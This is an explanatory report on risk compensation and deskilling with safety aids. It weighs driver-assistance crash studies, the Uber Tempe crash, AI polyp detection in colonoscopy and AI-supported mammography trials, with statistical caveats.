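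Group C's training was also different. The researchers had mostly told groups A and B about the systems' limits, but they stressed the benefits to group C and demonstrated them on the road. Group C also drove more on motorways and had newer software, so the study can't show which of these caused the difference. Training is a plausible cause, because in the earlier anti-lock brake experiment, people who had heard about the benefits drove faster.

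It is hard to say whether this is compensation or complacency. Much of what the analysts saw was deliberate, such as unwrapping a sandwich. But a driver might eat because the car feels safe, or because there is little else to do while it steers. The slow increase in groups A and B looks more like complacency.

Reagan and colleagues note that federal investigators found that driver inattention was a major factor in several fatal crashes involving partial automation. We can't tell from those investigations how often such crashes happen per mile, or how many crashes the systems prevented.

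### How Tesla drivers learned the reminders

Carmakers try to limit inattention by adding a driver monitor. In a second study described in the same IIHS release, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At that time, Autopilot measured attention only with a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a short while, the car displayed a reminder, which the driver could clear with a small tug on the wheel, a tap on the indicator stalk or a turn of a dial. If the driver did nothing, the warnings became louder and more urgent, and finally the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

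The volunteers drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen ended in a lockout, and one driver caused twelve of those.

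Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers were paying less attention, although a carmaker that tracked only escalations would conclude that they were paying much more. Video from the ten seconds before and after each reminder showed that drivers looked away from the road more, did other things more and had both hands off the wheel more often than at first. They also took their hands off again sooner after the reminder stopped. They had learned how long they could ignore the road and what small movement would stop the reminder.

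The effect on safety is less certain. The reminders got about half a second shorter, and several brief lapses may be less dangerous than one long one. With 14 drivers, one of whom caused most of the lockouts, the percentages could be quite different in another sample. The study is still good evidence that drivers can adapt to a monitor as well as to an assistant, because these drivers learned to apply the force on the wheel that the sensor measured.

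### Emergency braking and rear-end crashes

Emergency braking has by far the best crash record of these aids. The latest estimate comes from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. MITRE, a non-profit that runs the partnership's analysis, matched the equipment of 98 million cars to police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1% less often than cars without it (95% confidence interval 48.5 to 49.7%). The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for those with serious or fatal ones.

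To allow for differences in how much each group of cars was driven, PARTS compared these crashes with ones in which the car was hit from behind, which the brakes should hardly affect. Kahane and Dang made the same kind of comparison for anti-lock brakes.

The cars also differ in age, in who drives them and in where they go, and these differences can greatly affect the results. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (PARTS, 2025) reports that cars with lane departure warning, lane keeping and lane centring ran off the road 17,819 times and were hit from behind 131,119 times. Cars with none of these systems ran off the road 133,761 times and were hit from behind 586,899 times. Relative to the number of times they were hit from behind, the equipped cars had 40% fewer run-off-road crashes. After PARTS adjusted for the other differences, the reduction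 was 4%.

The 49% for emergency braking matches a figure that Cicchino, who works for IIHS, obtained by another method. She used odometer readings to estimate how far cars had driven, and found that Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than Rogues without it. Her result supports the first estimate, which one might otherwise doubt for the reasons above, especially as carmakers took part in the work. A car that brakes sharply may also get hit from behind more often, which would inflate that estimate.

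This is a net effect, so by the same reasoning as for stability control, the offset fraction is at most 0.51. The true figure may be far lower. If the brakes would have prevented 60% of these crashes with no change in driver behaviour, the offset would be about 0.18.

A count of rear-end crashes would miss other kinds of crash that drivers might have caused by compensating. Insurance claims cover more kinds, and they show no sign that other crashes offset the drop in rear-end ones. Claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with emergency braking and collision warning, and 13% lower for BMWs and Minis. Claims for damage to the driver's own car changed little for the Nissans and were 7% lower for the BMWs and Minis.

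The benefit has also grown, from 45.5% in model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% in model years 2021–2023, probably because the technology improved. Drivers could have become a little more careless over the same years, with the better technology masking the effect.

PARTS's newer report, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026), compares conditions and does not measure effectiveness, so it doesn't update the estimate. On dry roads, cars with emergency braking made up 20.6% of the cars that hit another from behind and 38.2% of the cars that were hit. On ice or frost the gap was much narrower, at 30.5% and 36.0%. Equipped cars were also over-represented among the striking cars on bends and with older drivers. Drivers trusting the brakes too much in winter, poor grip, obstructed sensors or a larger share of equipped cars in snowy states could explain the ice figures equally well. The data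 contain nothing on how people were driving.

### Partial automation and crash rates

The crash record of partial automation is much less clear. Cicchino used police reports from 17 states for 2013 to 2022 to compare cars that had partial automation with cars of the same make that had only the emergency features. She looked at rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorways, where these systems should help most.

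Nissan Rogues with partial automation had about a quarter fewer crashes of both kinds than Rogues with emergency features alone. Cicchino then repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use the system and its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. If partial automation was preventing the crashes, the difference should have largely disappeared on those roads.

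| Crashes of Nissan Rogues | Change with partial automation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, motorways | −26% | −45% to 0% |
| Rear-end, limits up to 35 mph | −43% | −59% to −20% |
| Lane departure, motorways | −25% | −44% to 0% |
| Lane departure, limits up to 35 mph | −31% | −49% to −7% |
| Lane departure, motorways in the dark | −43% | −65% to −6% |

The difference was at least as large on the slow roads, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains most of it. The last row suggests that headlights played a part. According to IIHS, Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have Nissan's better headlights. People who pay extra for the system may also be more careful drivers to begin with.

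Cicchino found that BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone, but the interval runs from 32% fewer to 17% more. She couldn't study the BMWs' rear-end crashes because the ones with partial automation also had a better version of emergency braking.

The insurance claims lead to much the same conclusion. Adding adaptive cruise control or partial automation to emergency braking made no further difference to claims for Nissans. BMWs with adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer property-damage claims, against 13% for those with emergency braking alone, but the BMWs with adaptive cruise control again had the better brakes. Adding lane centring brought no further reduction. Cicchino also cites a comparison of General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise that found no meaningful difference in crash risk.

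Nobody has shown from the records that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those the emergency features already prevent. All these cars are several years old, though, and newer systems may do better.

### Is compensation the reason?

Compensation would explain the contrast well. Emergency braking barely meets Hedlund's four conditions, since it may not act for months and doesn't otherwise make the drive easier. Partial automation meets all four, because the driver feels it working the whole time, has less to do, may be bored, and can choose the speed and where to look.

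There are other explanations, though, and together they could account for the missing benefit without any compensation at all.

The simplest explanation is that drivers seldom use the system. Cicchino reports that in an earlier trial of Pilot Assist, drivers had it on for an average of 8 to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version, and individuals ranged from 0.2 to 65%. In 28% of the cars that had Super Cruise, owners never used it. Crash records show only whether a car has the system, so the unused miles dilute any effect. If drivers had partial automation on for 20% of their motorway miles and it prevented 30% of the relevant crashes during those miles, the records would show a reduction of 6%, which would be impossible to detect with an interval as wide as the one for BMWs. A 30% increase in crashes while the system was on would be just as hard to detect.

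Emergency braking also leaves fewer crashes for partial automation to prevent. It already prevents about half of rear-end crashes, and partial automation has to prevent some of the rest, often with similar sensors that have the same weaknesses. The possible benefit on interstates is limited too, because they carried 26% of American traffic in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. Cicchino calculates that just 6% of all police-reported crashes were on an interstate and of a kind that partial automation might prevent, so even a very good system could not change the national total much by preventing crashes there.

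Lane departure prevention tests the idea that unobtrusive aids keep their benefit. It acts only in an emergency, yet cars with it run off the road only about 5% less often. One likely reason is that drivers turn it off. Cicchino cites a finding that only about half of drivers leave it on, even in cars that remember the setting. An aid can provide less benefit than expected because people find it irritating, which isn't risk compensation either.

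The behaviour studies show that people drive differently with partial automation, but the crash studies don't show how that change affects crashes. Nobody can calculate an offset fraction yet, because nobody has measured how many crashes partial automation would prevent if drivers stayed as attentive as before, and its observed effect is also too uncertain. Carmakers could supply much of the missing data, because many cars can record when the system is on. Cicchino recommends studies that use these records, which would at least remove the dilution from driving with the system off.

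The speed, the distraction and the longer following distance probably have opposing effects on safety. Partial automation quite possibly makes some trips safer and others more dangerous, depending on what the driver does with the spare attention.

### Letting the driver share the steering

If inattention is part of the problem, carmakers might reduce it by keeping the driver involved. Some systems switch off lane centring as soon as the driver turns the wheel. Others stay on while the driver makes small corrections within the lane, which engineers call cooperative steering.

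*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (IIHS, 2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems let drivers share the steering, while General Motors' and Tesla's did not. Each pair included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so the comparison was not simply between hands-free and hands-on systems.

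The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat. In one, the car overtakes a pickup whose trailer touches the lane line. In another, the pickup and trailer weave in and out of their lane. Owners of cars with shared steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel beside the steady trailer, and 48% less likely beside the weaving one. They were also more likely to say they would steer to one side, by 26% and 29% respectively. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about keeping their hands off the wheel.

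Most owners believed their car allowed shared steering, whether or not it did. This suggests that habit mattered more than knowledge. A driver who has to reactivate the system after every small correction may stop making corrections.

The survey measured what people said they would do. They had also chosen their own cars, so Ford and Nissan buyers may have been warier to begin with. The Volvo trial also gives some reason for doubt. Volvo's updates allowed drivers to steer more before lane centring disengaged, and the last of the three groups, which had both updates, was the most distracted. Shared steering may keep people willing to take the wheel but fail to keep them watching the road. A carmaker could test this properly at low cost by using software to enable shared steering in a random half of its cars.

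Another option is to cap the set speed at the legal limit, which would address speeding directly. But IIHS warns that this could put risky drivers off using adaptive cruise control at all, in which case they would also lose the longer following distance.

### The Tempe crash

In all these studies the driver decided how to use the extra safety, but before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, the company testing the car had made some of the most important decisions. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental system for fully automated driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its findings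 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then delayed braking for a second. Uber had programmed this delay to prevent needless emergency braking, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

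The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and, according to the NTSB, spent about a third of the trip looking towards it. She looked up about a second before the impact. The board gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency.

Uber had removed two other protections. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each test car, and then it cut this to one. The second person's main job was to record data, but two people are less likely to look away at the same moment, and it is much harder to watch television beside a colleague. Even if Uber had become more confident in the system, that was a poor reason to leave one person alone to watch something that usually works.

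The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's radar could interfere with Volvo's, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Turning the system off for these engineering reasons was not in itself risk compensation, but it removed a protection that ordinary buyers of the car had. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have moved. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

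After the crash Uber went back to two people in each car and changed its system so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

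## Polyp detection in colonoscopy

Researchers have mostly studied drivers while an aid was on. Colonoscopy is better suited to studying how an aid affects people's performance when it is off, because some clinics have used an AI assistant on some days and not others, with the same doctors working on both.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera into the large intestine, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining on a screen for small growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* (2026) reports that doctors miss 20 to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, and a higher share of small or flat ones.

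### How the AI marks polyps

Polyp-detection software uses a neural network trained on large collections of colonoscopy images and video with the polyps marked. During an examination, it analyses the live picture and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, sometimes with a sound. The doctor decides whether the box contains a real polyp and whether to remove it. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so if the doctor withdraws the colonoscope too fast or doesn't look behind a fold, a polyp may never appear on the screen.

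The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer after the examination. Removing adenomas prevents some cancers. But the rate probably also predicts cancer because it reflects how carefully and completely a doctor inspects the bowel, according to a letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). If so, raising the rate with software that points out tiny adenomas in plain view may prevent fewer cancers than raising it by the same amount through better inspection.

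### Trials and routine use

*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) summarises 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients. With AI, the detection rate was 20% higher in relative terms, doctors missed 55% fewer adenomas, and withdrawing the colonoscope took 9 seconds longer. Doctors also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, most of which would never have become cancer.

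These trials give the best estimate of the AI's direct effect, but they don't isolate it, because the doctors could see whether the AI was on. If the doctors searched less carefully when it was on, the results already include any resulting loss in detection.

Gains in routine use are smaller, and several studies have found none. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, cite a randomised trial in everyday practice and a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies, neither of which found a benefit for experienced doctors. In their own trial at three Norwegian clinics, they measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among doctors who had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, that share was 31.9% without AI and 39.5% with it. Among more experienced doctors, it was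 28.3% without AI and 26.7% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* describes a randomised trial at nine specialist centres in which the AI also failed to raise adenoma detection. The patients had Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that makes bowel cancer much more likely, and their doctors were presumably careful already.

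A study of 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital, *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, suggests that the gain from AI can disappear within a day. In a doctor's first three examinations of the day, the detection rate was 49.9% with AI and 39.4% without. In later examinations it was 39.9% with AI and 40.9% without. The researchers suspect alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to a warning they have seen too often. Alert fatigue isn't risk compensation, because doctors who ignore the AI's boxes lose its benefit without taking more risk than before.

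Something similar may have happened in Norway, where some doctors found the sound disturbing and false alarms could be exhausting. Pedersen and colleagues think experienced doctors may also be less willing to use the software effectively. The gap between trials and routine use therefore does not measure how much less carefully doctors search.

The gain should also be expressed as cancers prevented, because cancer is the harm patients care about. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AGA Guideline Paradox*, an AGA panel estimated that AI would prevent 11 cancers and 2 deaths per 10,000 people. The panel had very little confidence in the evidence and made no recommendation for or against the software.

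### The fall in unaided detection in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI makes doctors worse is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025). Four Polish clinics introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 as part of a larger randomised trial. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers later reviewed the clinics' records from about three months before the software arrived and three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

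The 19 doctors were far from beginners. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were 0.69 times the earlier odds (0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four clinics, though it rose for four of the doctors.

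The last row of the table is in some ways the most worrying, because doctors using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which this software raised detection by about 20%. The same effect here would have raised the doctors' rate from 28.4% to about 34%, a gain of 5.7 points. Instead, the rate fell by 3.1 points. The offset fraction would then be about 1.5, with a range of roughly 0.8 to 2.3 if we account only for chance variation in the Polish rates.

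This calculation assumes that patients in the two periods were equally likely to have adenomas, but they were not randomly assigned to a period. After adjustment, the odds of detection with AI were 0.80 times the odds before AI was introduced, with an interval of 0.63 to 1.02, so the direction of the change is uncertain.

Comparing AI days with non-AI days in the later period is fairer, since the date decided which patients got the AI. In that comparison, the AI added 2.9 points, with an interval from about −1.5 to 7.5, which is consistent with both the usual trial benefit and no benefit.

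Two explanations fit the three rates. The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, with the AI making up for part of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. If a careful doctor would have found adenomas in only 22.4% of the later patients, the AI's usual 20% gain would have raised the rate to about 27%, close to what the clinics recorded.

Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first account and infer that if using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, the unaided group in a randomised trial may also have performed worse than usual, in which case the trial would exaggerate the benefit of AI. This is a reasonable worry about any trial in which the same doctors alternate between working with and without AI. If it is right, the direct effect used above is too large.

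The fall in adenoma detection may have mattered less for cancer than the overall figure suggests. Doctors working without AI found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards. Advanced adenomas are the most likely to become cancer, so the additional adenomas that doctors missed seem to have been mostly less dangerous. But advanced adenomas are rare enough that the true detection rate could have fallen or risen by almost half.

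### Possible causes of the fall

At least six explanations are possible, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Less effort | Doctors inspect for less time or less thoroughly, and recover soon after the AI has gone |
| Narrower gaze | Eye tracking shows doctors looking at less of the screen, even on days without AI |
| Lost skill | Detection stays low for some time after the AI has gone |
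| Different patients | Clinics without AI had a similar fall in the same months |
| More examinations per doctor | The fall is largest among the busiest doctors or late in the day |
| Chance | New studies don't find the fall again |

Risk compensation in the strict sense is a poor explanation for the fall to 22.4%. The doctors could see when the AI was off, so a doctor who was compensating would have searched less carefully only when it was on. If the AI caused the fall, it probably did so through deskilling or through a habit that carried over from working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

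Inspection times would help show whether doctors put in less effort, but the Polish records did not include them. Other studies give no sign that AI makes doctors hurry. Withdrawal took slightly longer with AI in the randomised trials, and both groups of Norwegian doctors also took longer when using it. But some of the extra time presumably went on checking the boxes AI drew on the screen, so doctors could have searched less even though the examination took longer.

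Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, tracked the eyes of 21 people, about half of them novices, as they watched 29 short colonoscopy videos. Everyone watched each video once with the AI's boxes and once without, three weeks apart. Their eyes travelled 6.5% less far with the boxes. In videos without polyps, where people had to keep searching, the reduction was 11%.

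Troya and colleagues think the participants were waiting for a box to appear. Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, agree and worry that trainees who learn this way may never develop the search pattern of the best doctors. That may be right, but the participants found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps with or without AI, so the narrower gaze did not measurably reduce the number they found. They were also only watching, and *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* (2025) points out that a doctor in a real examination has to steer the tube at the same time.

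The same experiment shows that people may gain little speed from an aid that is much faster than they are. The software typically marked a polyp 1.2 seconds after it came into view, while people working alone took 3.0 seconds to press a button. With the software's help, they took 2.9 seconds, and they typically mistook normal lining for a polyp six times, compared with four when working alone. They may have lost much of the software's lead by checking whether each box was right, which is part of using the aid properly rather than a lapse in care.

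The mix of patients changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the clinics introduced the AI. This freed the clinics to examine more people from the waiting list who had symptoms or other medical reasons for a colonoscopy, and the number of these examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients examined without AI were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it.

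These recorded differences are too small to explain the result. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to lower the overall rate by 6 points, the share of older patients would have had to drop by almost 30 percentage points, far more than a three-year change in the median implies. The patients could still have differed in ways the researchers didn't record. For example, the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them. Because the suspension was national, a comparison with Polish clinics that had no AI would do much to show whether differences between patients explain the result.

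The doctors may also have been overworked, since the number of examinations nearly doubled. But the extra patients filled places that screening had left empty, so the doctors' total workload may hardly have changed. In Montreal, unaided detection was as high later in the day as in the first three examinations, which suggests that ordinary tiredness doesn't matter much.

Chance is a more plausible explanation for the 6-point fall than its confidence interval suggests. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors. On these figures, the five women account for about two thirds of the overall fall. The interval treats all 1,443 examinations as independent, so it is too narrow if a few doctors had unusually high rates in the autumn or unusually low rates in the winter. Rates also fell most at the clinics where they started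 highest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

### Letters about the study

Budzyń and Romańczyk told *GI & Hepatology News* that they had expected at most a small effect, and that a 6-point fall across several clinics and most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". The Polish researchers were more cautious in their December 2025 reply to the letters, calling the work "hypothesis-generating" and saying the field needed good studies to determine whether the effect was genuine.

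In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues interpret the change more favourably, as "skill reallocation". When software reliably spots polyps, a doctor can spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining and judging what to remove. Unaided performance may then decline while the doctor and the AI together do better. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it.

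Patients could benefit if doctors put the attention that AI frees to good use, but the Polish figures don't support this. If doctors had done so, detection with AI should have been higher than the unaided rate before AI was introduced, but it was lower. There might still be a benefit that the study didn't measure, such as better decisions about which polyps to remove.

Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest instead that the harm may be greater for sessile serrated lesions, which the study's detection rate excluded. These lesions are flat and hard to see, and they can also lead to cancer. The Polish researchers agree that any loss of skill could be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort.

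### Later studies of unaided detection

Some studies of colonoscopy weaken the case that AI is causing deskilling, but news coverage has sometimes been less cautious about the claim. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, writes that the evidence suggests deskilling is starting to happen in medicine and other fields.

The Norwegian trial is the most direct test of lasting skill loss. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the clinics removed it. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp of at least 5 mm in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, at least for polyps of this size. The less experienced doctors showed no measurable loss of skill either, though several did very few examinations in the last phase.

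Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so a temporary habit of relying on it would lower detection among the Polish doctors but fade among the Norwegians. Two other differences may matter as much. The AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to depend on it. The Norwegian count also left out polyps under 5 mm, which may account for much of the drop in Polish detection.

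A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation, because its doctors worked with and without AI over the same period. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 matched patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. This counts against the idea that alternating between the two makes doctors worse, although Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors could improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

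According to the letter to *Endoscopy*, doctors in the Japanese data who worked without AI found more large adenomas than doctors with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter's explanation is that AI may distract doctors with trivial polyps, but more likely the matching failed and sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI. If the two groups of patients were really alike, doctors using AI must have overlooked more than half of the cancers, which seems hard to believe.

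Another Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better without it than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the difference. The case for a loss of unaided skill therefore still depends mainly on one comparison of two consecutive three-month periods.

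### Monitoring the doctor's technique

Polyp-detection software doesn't correct poor technique. Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current systems don't warn a doctor who withdraws the tube too quickly or leaves part of the lining unseen. An AI monitor could give these warnings. Longer withdrawal times are associated with higher detection. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* reports a study of 18 doctors in which looking towards the edges of the screen was also associated with higher detection.

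Northwestern University's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) describes an AI monitor that assesses a colonoscopy from its recorded video. The monitor could make audits much cheaper, but it can raise polyp detection only if doctors change their technique in response.

AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a randomised trial of 400 patients and 18 doctors in which live feedback on gaze raised detection. An eye tracker on the monitor recorded where the doctor was looking, and during withdrawal the system guided the doctor's gaze towards the outer 16 of 25 squares on the screen. The adenoma detection rate was 53.3% with guidance and 39.2% without. If each group had 200 patients, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 4 to 24 percentage points. Doctors spent almost the same time on inspection with guidance (8.4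 minutes) as without (8.0 minutes), so the gain probably came from where they looked.

The trial has limits similar to the polyp-detection trials. The doctors knew when they had guidance, and they found advanced adenomas and sessile serrated lesions no more often with it, so the effect on cancer is uncertain. An eye tracker with a grid may not count as AI, but the approach would work the same way with more sophisticated software.

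A monitor of this kind gives doctors less opportunity to relax than an assistant that looks for polyps on their behalf, because it responds when their technique slips. They might still learn to satisfy the monitor without searching properly, as the Tesla drivers did with small tugs on the wheel. For example, they could glance at the edge of the screen without taking in what is there.

Researchers could give some doctors polyp detection, some gaze guidance, some both and some neither, and then test all of them with both tools switched off. That would show whether gaze guidance protects the search habits that polyp detection may weaken.

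## Breast screening with fewer human readings

In colonoscopy, AI was added to the examination, and a doctor still searched every patient's whole bowel. Some breast screening programmes have instead used AI so that fewer doctors read each image. The programme makes this decision, not the individual doctor, and openly cites reduced workload as a reason.

### Two readers and a risk score

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), because one may see a cancer that the other misses. In Germany they read independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Only about six in 1,000 screened women turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal images. Many countries are also short of radiologists.

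AI software can score each examination for the risk of cancer. A programme can then keep two readers for high-scoring examinations and use one for the rest. Dropping the second reading uses up some of the programme's safety margin, because a second reader can catch a tumour that the first overlooks.

### The MASAI trial

The largest randomised test of this approach is the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). It randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in 2021 and 2022 to one of two groups (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two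 read each of the 7% that scored 10.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more, but radiologists had instructions to read each image first and then turn on the marks.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results after two years of follow-up. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round. Some are tumours that the radiologists missed.

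| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9 to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

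Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but the last two rows add up to 420 with AI and 355 without. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 65 extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening or later, some might never have caused harm, and some of the difference may be chance. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. But low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase, and the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were large or of an aggressive type. The gain in health is therefore likely, but probably smaller than the 29% increase in detection suggests.

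### The PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. PRAIM kept both human readings, so it comes closer than MASAI to measuring what AI adds when the number of human readings stays the same.

The German software tagged a little over half of all examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations to be normal, the software displayed an alert showing the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The safety net is an AI monitor because it responds to the radiologist's decision, while the normal tag works more like an assistant.

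Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist may have caught some of them.

The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a rise of 17.6% (5.7 to 30.8%). Recalls were about the same. These figures are adjusted, which a randomised trial would not have needed, because the radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination. Some used it to read the examinations the AI had labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function. That left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the reported gain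 comes from the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment in several ways and it held up.

More than half of the extra cancers were in situ. Invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, with a confidence interval from a 4.3% decrease to a 21.3% increase. Figures for interval cancers were not yet available when the study was published.

### How the gain was divided

The direct effect of AI here is the number of extra cancers radiologists would find with AI if two of them still read every image as carefully as before. MASAI had no such group, so calculating its offset fraction requires estimating what the missing second readings would have found.

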